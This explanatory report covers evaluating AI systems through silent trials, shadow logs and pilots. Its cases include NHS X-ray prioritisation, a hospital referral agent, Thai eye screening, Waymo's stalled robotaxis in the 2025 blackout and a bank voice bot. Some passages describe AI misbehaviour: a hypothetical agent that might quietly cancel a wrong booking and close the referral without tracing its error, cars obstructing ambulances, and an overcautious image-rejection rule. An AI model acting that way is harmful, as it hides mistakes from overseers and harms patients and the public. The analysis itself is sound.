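A recent trial in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) shows what a well-planned shadow deployment can measure. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) report running an AI system silently in seven NHS trusts, the organisations that run local hospitals. The system, made by Annalise.ai, can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and a hospital has to decide in advance which of them will move an X-ray up the radiologist's queue.

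To choose which findings should prompt an early reading, the team compared X-rays from 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer against 13,802 consecutive X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024, during the silent run. A finding that was much more common among the cancer patients was a good reason to read an X-ray early.

| Findings that move an X-ray up the queue | Known cancers flagged | Ordinary X-rays flagged |
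|---|---|---|
| 18, chosen by how much more common they were in cancer patients | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32, chosen by a panel of clinicians who also saw these figures | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 that the team had classed as high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The team chose the 32 findings. The figures in the last column come from the silent run. Hospitals need them for planning and could not have got them from old cancer cases. With 21.6 percent of X-rays prioritised, radiologists across the seven trusts would have had about 50 prioritised X-rays a day in total.

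The accuracy figures are weaker because nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, and two months is too short to find out. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1 percent did, or 138 people, and that the system would flag the same share of them as in the first group. When they varied the assumed cancer rate from 0.5 to 2 percent, the estimated specificity stayed between 78.7 and 79.9 percent, so the rate matters little for that figure. It matters more for their most impressive figure, an estimate that 99.95 percent of the X-rays the system did not flag would be free of detectable cancer. If 1 percent of patients have cancer, a system that flagged nothing would score 99 percent on that measure.

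Bramley and colleagues say their results are a calibration rather than an independent validation, because they chose the findings using the same data. Some of them work for Annalise.ai or for Sectra, which supplied the platform for the system.

The trial sampled a narrow range of working conditions. It ran in two summer months, so it did not cover a winter wave of chest infections. It also left out X-rays from emergency departments and wards. The article has no breakdown by shift, workload or computer downtime.

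### When nobody acts on the output

In a silent trial, radiologists read the X-rays in the usual order. Bramley and colleagues leave the AI's effect on reporting times, including for patients with other illnesses, to later studies. This effect depends heavily on workload.

Suppose a department receives 100 chest X-rays a day and has five radiologists who can report 20 each. The system flags 22, and the radiologists read those first. On an ordinary day this makes little difference, because they finish all 100 by the evening. Then two radiologists fall ill, and the department can report only 60. After the 22 flagged X-rays, there is time for 38 of the other 78. The backlog would grow by 40 a day even without the system, but now all 40 are X-rays the system didn't flag. After a week, some patients with a treatable illness other than cancer could be waiting much longer than before.

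A team could simulate this queue from the times in the trial's log, but it would have to assume that radiologists read as fast and as carefully as before. They might look less closely at X-rays the system had not flagged, or ignore the flags after a run of false alarms. With the 32 findings, about 22 of every 23 flagged X-rays would be false alarms for cancer.

In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) describe several such reactions. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong prediction because a machine made it. Clinicians may also change their routines in ways that keep alerts from leading to action, so the model stops helping patients even though it is as accurate as before. Predictions can also spoil later data. If a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the patient early,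 the patient may recover. A model retrained on that record could underestimate the risk to similar patients.

These are scale effects, so a longer silent trial would not reveal them. Studies of live use could, but they are rare. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of how clinical AI performs and how hospitals monitor it after development. They included only 18, some of which were not about live use. The problems reported in these studies included signs of automation bias and extra work for staff. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025 and found clinical effectiveness evaluations for only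 three. The evidence about many systems therefore probably covers only accuracy.

### The record as answer key

Researchers score a silent trial by comparing the model's predictions with the right answers, which they usually take from the hospital's records. In the Toronto trial, the right answer was whether the child had surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this depends partly on the family's wishes and the surgeon's judgement. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered by itself, a correct prediction of recovery counted as an error.

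The Manchester team included only the 1,282 cancer patients whose original X-ray report had mentioned something abnormal, leaving out cancers that the radiologist had overlooked. This makes sense for a system that only reorders a queue, since reading an X-ray sooner does not help if the reader then misses the tumour. But it means the 95.9 percent applies only to cancers that a human had already noticed. If radiologists overlook more when tired or rushed, the team also removed a disproportionate number of the X-rays read under those conditions.

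A record can look regular because somebody worked around a difficulty, as when copied wristband barcodes produced perfect scanning logs. An agent can lose marks when a clerk's departure goes unrecorded, as in the earlier refund example, but it can also gain marks it hasn't earned. For example, a nurse might photograph a patient's eye three times in a dark room, delete two blurred pictures and save the third. A silent model that takes its images from the archive would receive only the good one. The researchers would see neither the blurred pictures nor the nurse's extra work, and would conclude that image quality in the clinic is fine. Connecting the model directly to the camera would solve this particular problem, but the team would first have to know that nurses delete pictures.

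### Ten steps in shadow deployment

The kidney and X-ray models each produce one result per image, so a silent trial gives the same result as live use would. When an agent takes several steps, as in the refund example, this is true only of the first step.

Consider an agent that handles referrals for kidney scans. It has to:

1. read the referral letter;
2. open the child's record;
3. choose the type of scan;
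4. check allergies and earlier results;
5. set the urgency;
6. find a free appointment;
7. book it;
8. send instructions to the family;
9. answer their reply;
10. close the referral.

At each step in the shadow deployment, the agent receives the contents of the clerk's screen and proposes an action, which the software compares with what the clerk does. Only the clerk's action takes effect.

Suppose two children have the same name, and at step 2 the agent picks the wrong one while the clerk picks the right one. The log records one disagreement. At step 3 the agent sees the correct record because the clerk opened it. The agent gets everything else right and scores nine out of ten for this referral.

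In live use, the agent would have carried on with the wrong child, checking that child's allergies, booking a scan the child didn't need and writing to the wrong family. Each action would have looked consistent with the ones before it. When the family wrote back to say they knew nothing about a scan, the agent might have traced the mistake, or it might have apologised, cancelled the appointment and closed the referral, leaving the other child without a scan.

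If the agent gets 2 percent of steps wrong when it starts from the situation a clerk has left, and these mistakes are independent, the log for 1,000 referrals of 10 steps each will show about 200 mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake in a referral is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 percent, so about 183 referrals will be affected. A team can get both numbers from the log, and it should look at the second, because a 98 percent score for single steps sounds much better than an 82 percent score for whole referrals.

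The log does not contain the agent's error rate after a mistake, *r*, because the clerk always corrects the mistake before the next step. An average of 0.854 steps per referral come after a first mistake, counting referrals without mistakes as zero. The expected number of wrong steps per referral in live use is therefore 0.183 + 0.854*r*.

| After its first mistake, the agent ... | *r* | Wrong steps in the shadow log, per 1,000 referrals | Wrong steps in live use, per 1,000 referrals |
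|---|---|---|---|
| is as reliable as before | 0.02 | 200 | 200 |
| gets three in ten later steps wrong | 0.30 | 200 | 439 |
| gets every later step wrong | 1.00 | 200 | 1,037 |

The same shadow log is compatible with all three rows. Running the trial for another six months would make the estimate of 200 more precise but would not distinguish between them.

Research on software-writing agents gives some reason to worry about the lower rows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. In a ten-step task, an error at step 2 can affect the eight steps that follow.

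The shadow log can also make an agent look worse than it is. A good agent may notice at step 7 that the date of birth on the booking doesn't match the letter, then go back and correct the record, so fewer than 183 referrals would end badly. Some disagreements between the agent and the clerk are also harmless. If the agent would phone the family before booking and the clerk books first, the log shows two mistakes where there are none. Without further tests, nobody can tell whether the log makes a particular agent look better or worse than it is.

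The effect of clerks' work on the agent's score is likely to be largest in irregular conditions, because that is when clerks do most to keep a case on track. If the booking system is down on a Monday morning, a clerk might ring the scanning department, write the appointment on paper and type it in at noon. The agent then receives a referral with the booking already made, and its score for that morning may be excellent even though it skipped the work that the outage made difficult.

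Engineers can avoid part of this problem by letting the agent act in a copy of the booking system, where its mistakes persist. The results then depend on how realistically the engineers simulate the families and the scanning department. Without such a copy, only a pilot tests the agent's later steps.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google ran one of the first pilots of this kind in medicine with a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The pilot took place in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result took up to ten weeks. The AI system could in principle give an answer within ten minutes, and it was more than 90 percent accurate in laboratory tests.

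Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use a deep learning system in eleven clinics and interviewed them about it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The visits took place over eight months (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020), alongside a study of the system's accuracy with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

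The developers had trained the model on high-quality images, and for safety they had designed it to reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. They also had to upload the images to a remote server over slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic could screen only ten people in the first two hours.

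A silent trial in the same clinics could have found some of these problems. If the researchers had connected the model to the cameras, its log would have recorded the rejected images and upload times, which alone would have been a serious warning. Accuracy figures can hide rejections because researchers may calculate them only for images the system accepts. A system that correctly reads 95 percent of the images it accepts but rejects one in five gives a correct answer for only 76 of every 100 images.

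Nobody could have told from the log why the images were poor. A dark picture might come from a faulty camera, an untrained nurse or an eye condition, and each needs a different remedy. The observers were in the room and could see the lighting. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), an account of AI in poorer settings, adds that clinics lacked suitable rooms for taking pictures.

The log also couldn't have recorded the queue, the edited images or the wasted journeys, because nothing happens to the patient when a silent system rejects a picture. Under the old process, the nurse would have sent the same picture to the specialist, who might well have been able to read it. It took live use to show that the seemingly cautious rule of referring every patient with a rejected image could make people lose a day's work. This problem led the team to change the rule. Beede reports that under the amended protocol,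 eye specialists first reviewed each rejected image together with the patient's medical records, and referred only the patients who needed it.

Observers also found benefits that a silent trial would have missed. Nurses could tell a patient about a positive result immediately and with more confidence, which led to quicker referrals. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede described her as unstoppable with the tool.

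The fieldwork has its own limits. It describes what happened in the clinics in much more detail than how often, and it had no comparison group of clinics without the system. Patients had consented to close supervision, so the setting was not quite ordinary. The observers worked with the company that made the product, although if anything this makes their critical findings more believable. Eight months of visits to eleven clinics also take far more work than exporting a log, but the lighting and slow connections were everyday conditions that observers would probably have noticed within a few days in each clinic. Observers could miss a rare event, such as a week when half the nurses are ill, just as easily as a silent trial could.

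In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the system at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. This may be the study that Beede's team accompanied. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5 percent for the specialists who checked every image. It caught 91.4 percent of these cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues still conclude that any large-scale introduction of the system must take local surroundings and workflows into account. According to Google, the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

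## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

An AI system can handle nearly every case well and still fail when hundreds of copies need a human at the same moment. This happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and driverless taxis stopped in the road. The taxis belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

A robotaxi is an AI agent that drives on streets. When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about what to do, it can escalate by sending a question to a remote human worker.

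### Permits for driverless taxis in California

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle is technically fit for public roads and under what conditions. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers. It created two pilot permits in 2018 and two deployment permits in 2020, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The table summarises the main permit conditions in the CPUC's application guide, *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024).

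| CPUC permit | Safety driver in the car | Fares | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | DMV testing permit; 30 days on California roads |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | DMV driverless testing permit; 30 days on California roads; a passenger safety plan, for information only |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | DMV deployment permit; 30 days in the intended area and conditions |
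| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | As for drivered deployment, plus a passenger safety plan that the CPUC reviews after public comment |

One car can complete the 30 days for the whole fleet, and one permit covers any number of cars. Companies must train their remote operators, but the conditions don't require a minimum number of operators per car.

That number matters because the stages differ in how quickly a human can step in. A car with a safety driver has its own human, who can take over at a dark junction within seconds, while a car without one shares a remote desk with the rest of the fleet. The stages with safety drivers can therefore provide good evidence about the driving software but very little about how well the remote desk works.

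Waymo applied for driverless deployment in December 2022, less than four weeks after the CPUC approved its driverless pilot. San Francisco's transport agencies objected. They wanted Waymo to prove itself in "the most demanding circumstances" first, and asked the CPUC to exclude downtown and peak hours from the deployment and to let the fleet grow only in set steps. Most of the robotaxis they had documented blocking traffic were not Waymo's, but the city could not tell whether Waymo's cars performed better or had simply driven fewer miles.

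The CPUC approved Waymo's application on 10 August 2023, for the whole city at all hours, with no limit on fleet size. In *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the CPUC explained that its rules required no particular progression and set no threshold for past performance, and that judging the vehicles' technical ability was the DMV's job. It considered the city's incidents too anecdotal to change the outcome. Waymo's driverless cars in California had not been in a collision that caused an injury, which was a point in the company's favour. But the CPUC wrote that it was still concerned about risks, "known and unknown", as driverless fleets grew.

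Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, received similar permission the same month, and within days its cars had frozen at junctions and blocked emergency crews. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet.

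The DMV adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026, four months after the blackout, although it had begun drafting them in 2024. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply for deployment, and an ordinary car model needs 50,000 test miles in each phase.
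- They must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.
- They must answer first responders within 30 seconds, and start directing cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or permitted weather.

The mileage rule closes a gap, but it does not test operations at scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the company's fleet at 3,000 cars and its weekly driving at over four million miles. At that rate, ten cars could complete 50,000 miles in under four weeks, and a desk serving ten cars would almost never be busy. The 30-second rule sets a staffing standard only for calls from emergency crews. The DMV's list has no similar limit for answering requests from the cars.

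### The evening of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, in a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) disclosed how many long stops its cars had made, though not how many cars had stalled, and supplied a timeline:

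- **12:00 noon:** The first traffic signals go dark. For several hours, Waymo's cars cross dark junctions without notable problems.
- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for human confirmation rise far above the usual level. Answers take longer, and some cars wait at dark junctions.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspends the taxi service and speeds up parking or recalling the cars.
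- **The next day:** Service resumes, except in areas that still have no power.

A pilot that covered only the first five hours of the blackout would have produced a favorable report, because the signals were already dark and the cars were handling them.

The city gave a harsher account of the evening. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Mayor Daniel Lurie personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the streets.

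Waymo wrote in January that it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. This is consistent with the city's figure, since a car can hold up an ambulance without first responders moving it. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives apologised, and one of them, Sam Cooper, acknowledged that the company had not handled the calls well.

### What the 1,593 stops were

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Some reports gave this as the number of cars that stopped. SFCTA, for example, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Only 829 Waymo cars in total drove in the area during those 11 hours, so the average was 1.9 stops per car. Some cars probably stopped several times and others not at all.

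The count follows a CPUC definition, which requires a car to be stationary for at least 120 seconds and unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People retrieved the rest manually, which is consistent with the city's figure of at least 63 retrievals, just under 4 percent of the total.

The 96 percent figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a car that blocked a lane counts as resolved if it then drove away, whether it was there for three minutes or forty. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

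Waymo objects that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic, because not all of them happened at dark signals. It says some cars were stuck in congestion or behind other stationary vehicles, and some were responding to erratic drivers. It also argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. The objection is reasonable, and it is a reason not to attribute all 1,593 stops to the remote desk. But Waymo could narrow the desk's possible share considerably by publishing the number of such stops on an ordinary Saturday or in each hour of the blackout. If most came after 5 p.m., when the signals had been dark for hours and the only change was that the desk had become slow to answer, the desk would be the most likely cause.

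The cars themselves did fairly well. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every one of the 1,593 stops had happened at a different dark signal, over three quarters of the crossings would have gone ahead without a two-minute wait. An evaluator who tested individual cars at dark junctions could have found them quite competent.

Regulators' data may also fail to show a repeat of the blackout stoppages. The DMV's new rules require companies to report "immobilizations", including whether several cars stopped simultaneously. But under the definition in the Assembly's paper, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on site or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for an answer and then continues by itself would not count. This definition would have excluded over 96 percent of the stops on 20 December. The CPUC's two-minute definition covers them,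 but Waymo maintains that its regular stoppage reports to the CPUC are confidential, and it disclosed the December figure as an exception.

### From precaution to backlog

Waymo programmed its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for a reply. The staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific questions, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice.

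Three days after the blackout, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time too many requests came in at once, and the staff answering them fell behind.

Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), a blog post about the incident, calls this a case of saturation and notes that a company can rent more computing power at short notice but not more human operators. The precaution had become a cause of failure, because each waiting car was being cautious by its own rules, but together they obstructed the streets.

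Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that, before Waymo gave its explanation, some experts suspected the blackout had interrupted mobile phone service and cut the cars off from the desk. If so, extra staff would have made no difference. Waymo's account makes this unlikely to be the main cause, because requests had to reach the desk to form a backlog. But the only direct evidence is in Waymo's own logs, and some cars could also have lost their connection.

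In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could cause even longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. He noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is 400th in the queue for help, the cars behind it stay stuck even if their requests are answered first. Smith was speculating about the cause, and Waymo has not published how it ordered the requests.

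Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in waiting cars had also delayed answers on the first-responder hotline, so emergency crews trying to get a car moved had to wait.

### An illustrative queue

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived that evening or how many people were answering them. In February 2026, it said about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars in its fleet. The ratio on the night of the blackout may have been different. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give a ratio. The following example therefore uses invented numbers to show the mechanism.

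Suppose 40 helpers each answer two requests a minute, so together they can answer 80. On an ordinary evening, 20 requests arrive each minute and no car waits. In a blackout, 100 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 minutes for an answer.

If *a* requests arrive each minute and the desk clears *c*, the backlog after *t* minutes is (*a* − *c*) × *t* when *a* is larger than *c*. The wait for a new request is the backlog divided by *c*. If *a* is smaller than *c*, there is no lasting backlog, only short waits when several requests arrive together.

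| Situation | Helpers | Cleared per minute | Arriving per minute | Waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fleet, large outage | 40 | 80 | 100 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| Full fleet, smaller outage | 40 | 80 | 60 | 0 | None |
| A tenth of the fleet, same desk, large outage | 40 | 80 | 10 | 0 | None |
| A tenth of the fleet, a tenth of the desk, large outage | 4 | 8 | 10 | 60 | 7.5 minutes |

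The smaller outage triples the normal number of requests but causes no delay, because the wait stays near zero until requests exceed 80 a minute. Above that rate, the wait grows for as long as the outage lasts. A manager who saw only the smaller outage would have good reason to think, as Waymo did, that the procedure worked in outages.

If a pilot had a tenth of the fleet and the full desk, even the large outage would use only an eighth of the helpers' capacity. Pilots are likely to be staffed this way, because a company that is still learning will want plenty of people on hand. The pilot would show the same delay as full service only if the company also cut the desk to four people and a large outage occurred during the pilot. On an ordinary evening, the four helpers would receive two requests a minute and could answer eight, so the pilot would appear to work well.

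The example leaves out that a car waiting at one junction cannot send a request from the next, so new requests fall as the backlog grows. Suppose the 100 requests a minute come from 2,000 cars, each of which asks once every 20 minutes while it is moving. When 400 cars are waiting, the other 1,600 send only 80 requests a minute, and the backlog stops growing at a wait of five minutes. The desk keeps up only because a fifth of the fleet is standing still. In a real city, those 400 cars would also block other traffic, which could lead to new requests.

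Ten more helpers or a fifth fewer requests would stop the backlog in the example from growing. The company could also take cars off the road, but it would have to act quickly, since every minute of overload adds 15 seconds to the wait. Requests would fall only gradually, because recalled cars still have to cross dark junctions on the way to a depot or a parking space.

### Waymo's fixes and its critics

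Waymo's filing describes two technical changes. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars have more context and need fewer confirmations. By March, Waymo had also introduced a system for ranking urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. It declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

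Marking a region could well be enough for another power cut, because cars there would send fewer requests. It would help less in an earthquake or a flood, when cars send requests for other reasons. It also removes some human checks when traffic is unusually disorderly. Whether that is safe depends on how often the staff answering requests told a car not to cross, and the filing has no figures on this. If they almost never did, the checks added little but delay.

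Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble in the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo suspended it about 55 minutes after the surge in requests, according to its own timeline. The new alert should shorten that delay if someone has the authority to act on it.

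Koopman also thinks regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Cummings would add federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. In 2023, San Francisco had asked for fleets to grow in set steps. Fleet size is a sensible trigger for a new review, but the blackout suggests regulators should also look at the number of cars per helper.

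The CPUC's application guide comes close to this. Since August 2024 at the latest, the agency has used it to ask applicants how fleet size and staffing would affect their safety measures, and what criteria would prompt a change as the service grew. Waymo had received its permit a year earlier.

In January 2026, the CPUC asked whether companies should submit a new 30-day attestation when they change where or how their cars operate, for instance by adding freeways. Waymo opposed this, arguing that the attestation is meant to ensure that new companies have experience on California's roads, which established companies already have. It also opposed any fixed standard for how quickly customer support must answer passengers, because staffing and response times vary as fleets grow and the cars need less help. Waymo said the CPUC's rulemaking did not need to address any aspect of the blackout.

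Waymo is probably right that another 30-day attestation would achieve little, but mainly because the requirement is so weak. One car driving for a month would not have revealed the backlog. The company's argument from experience is less convincing. Its cars had driven tens of millions of miles in California before the blackout, but never on a day when so many of them needed an answer at the same time. Changes to the operating area can also cause unexpected problems. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026 after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101.

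Outsiders still know little about the remote assistance teams these services depend on. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office wrote to seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, to ask how often humans intervene and how the companies organise the work. Markey argues that a car without a safety driver needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human at the wheel.

### Crowds and floods in 2026

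No blackout of similar size seems to have hit Waymo's San Francisco fleet since, so its changes to how the cars handle dark traffic signals remain largely unproven. Other events have tested how Waymo responds when many of its cars have trouble at once.

On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after the fireworks stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Unlike the blackout, this surge was predictable from the calendar. Extra staff at the remote desk might not have helped much, since a car with an empty battery needs a tow truck, and retrieval crews are also a shared resource that can run out.

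Rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in San Francisco. Several cars had caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's (2026) *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before more storms arrived, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

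In December 2025, Waymo suspended service almost six hours after the first signals went dark, and eleven months later it did so in advance. Suspending early is a reasonable way to protect the streets, but it doesn't show that the fleet can operate in such conditions. It also works only when there is a forecast, and an earthquake would strike with the whole fleet on the road. By August 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If those cities share one remote desk, an emergency in one could slow the desk's responses to cars in all the others.

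### Software agents that escalate to people

Any group of agents that sends questions to a limited number of people can overload them, especially when one cause makes many agents unsure at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 office agents, and each escalates twice in an eight-hour day. If the requests are spread evenly, about four arrive each minute. If a shared database then fails and every agent escalates once within ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute, 24 times the usual load.

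A delay usually does less harm in an office than at a junction, because one refund request can wait until the afternoon without blocking the others. But an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave a customer's account locked or an appointment reserved, and people who get no answer often write again, which adds to the backlog.

An agent's safety therefore depends partly on what it does while it waits for help. Smith argues that a waiting robotaxi should keep moving safely or reach a safe state, not simply pause in a lane of traffic. A software agent could similarly release the records it has locked, tell the customer to expect a delay, and leave notes so that a person can take over. A pilot in which helpers answer within seconds would hardly test this behavior, because the agent would almost never have to wait.

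Waymo has to buy and equip each car it adds to its fleet, but a company can start another thousand AI agents in an afternoon, often while cutting the staff who used to do the work. The number of agents per helper can therefore rise a great deal between the pilot and full release, even if the agents themselves stay the same.

A pilot team can estimate the risk from figures it probably already has: how often each agent escalates in the busiest hour, how long an answer takes, and how many people will be on duty after release. If 1,000 agents each escalate once in that hour and an answer takes three minutes, the company needs at least 50 people answering full time. Estimating how many requests an outage would produce is harder, and the team would need records of past outages or a surge rehearsal to do it. The team would also need to repeat the calculation whenever the number of agents or helpers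 changed. After the blackout, Waymo said it was adjusting its confirmation checks, which dated from its early deployment, to the current size of its fleet.

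## Customer-service and ordering agents at peak demand

A pilot could easily miss an event as rare as a blackout on the scale of San Francisco's. But call centres and drive-through restaurants get busy at roughly the same hours every day, so almost any live trial will include busy periods. If 100 restaurants test an ordering agent for a week, the trial covers about 1,400 lunch and dinner rushes. Whether the company learns from them depends on what it measures.

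Companies mostly quote totals and averages, such as calls saved per week or the share of orders completed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the fast-food chain Taco Bell both measured their customer-facing AI agents this way. In August 2025, the bank reversed a decision it had based on such measures, and a Taco Bell executive publicly questioned where the chain should use its agent.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

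Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot identified what callers wanted and transferred them to a specialist when necessary. The bank said that automating simple queries let its staff focus on complex ones.

The bank does not appear to have published how it tested the bot beforehand, so the size and length of any trial are unknown. Commonwealth Bank's general policy, *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), says that developers should test a model's accuracy, an independent colleague must review it, and an authorised person must approve it. Staff then check the live model periodically. These steps assess whether the model works, but not how many people the call centre still needs, which the bank misjudged.

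In late July, at most about eight weeks after the launch, the bank confirmed that it was cutting 45 jobs (Reuters, 2025). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro.

However, the Finance Sector Union, which represents staff, says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union was fighting the job cuts, so it had a reason to stress this. But after the union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which cites the Australian Financial Review.

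*CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reported that the bank reversed the cuts on 21 August after a three-week review. The bank told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised and let the 45 people choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving with a payout. According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last several months.

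Eight weeks of data could include hundreds of thousands of calls and still give little idea of how demand changes over a year, because a rise in demand that lasts for months is a single episode.

### What 2,000 fewer calls can justify

The bank's two figures are hard to reconcile. If 45 people lose their jobs because of 2,000 calls a week, each was answering about 44 of those calls a week, or nine per working day. At six minutes a call, that is less than an hour's work a day. The bank may have counted other savings, such as shorter calls because the bot sent callers to the right specialist, but it has not published the calculation.

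The fall of 2,000 calls a week was also small, at under 1 percent of the total. Microsoft, which built the bank's current customer service platform with it, says the contact centre was handling 50,000 phone calls a day. Call volume at a large bank almost certainly varies by more than 2,000 calls from week to week, so a fall of that size would be hard to detect without a comparison group of callers who didn't get the bot.

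Both sides could have been right about the calls. The bot may have dealt with 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have answered, while total calls rose by more than 2,000 for other reasons. The 2,000 figure is a fair measure of the bot's effect, but the bank needed to know the rise in total calls to decide how many people to employ.

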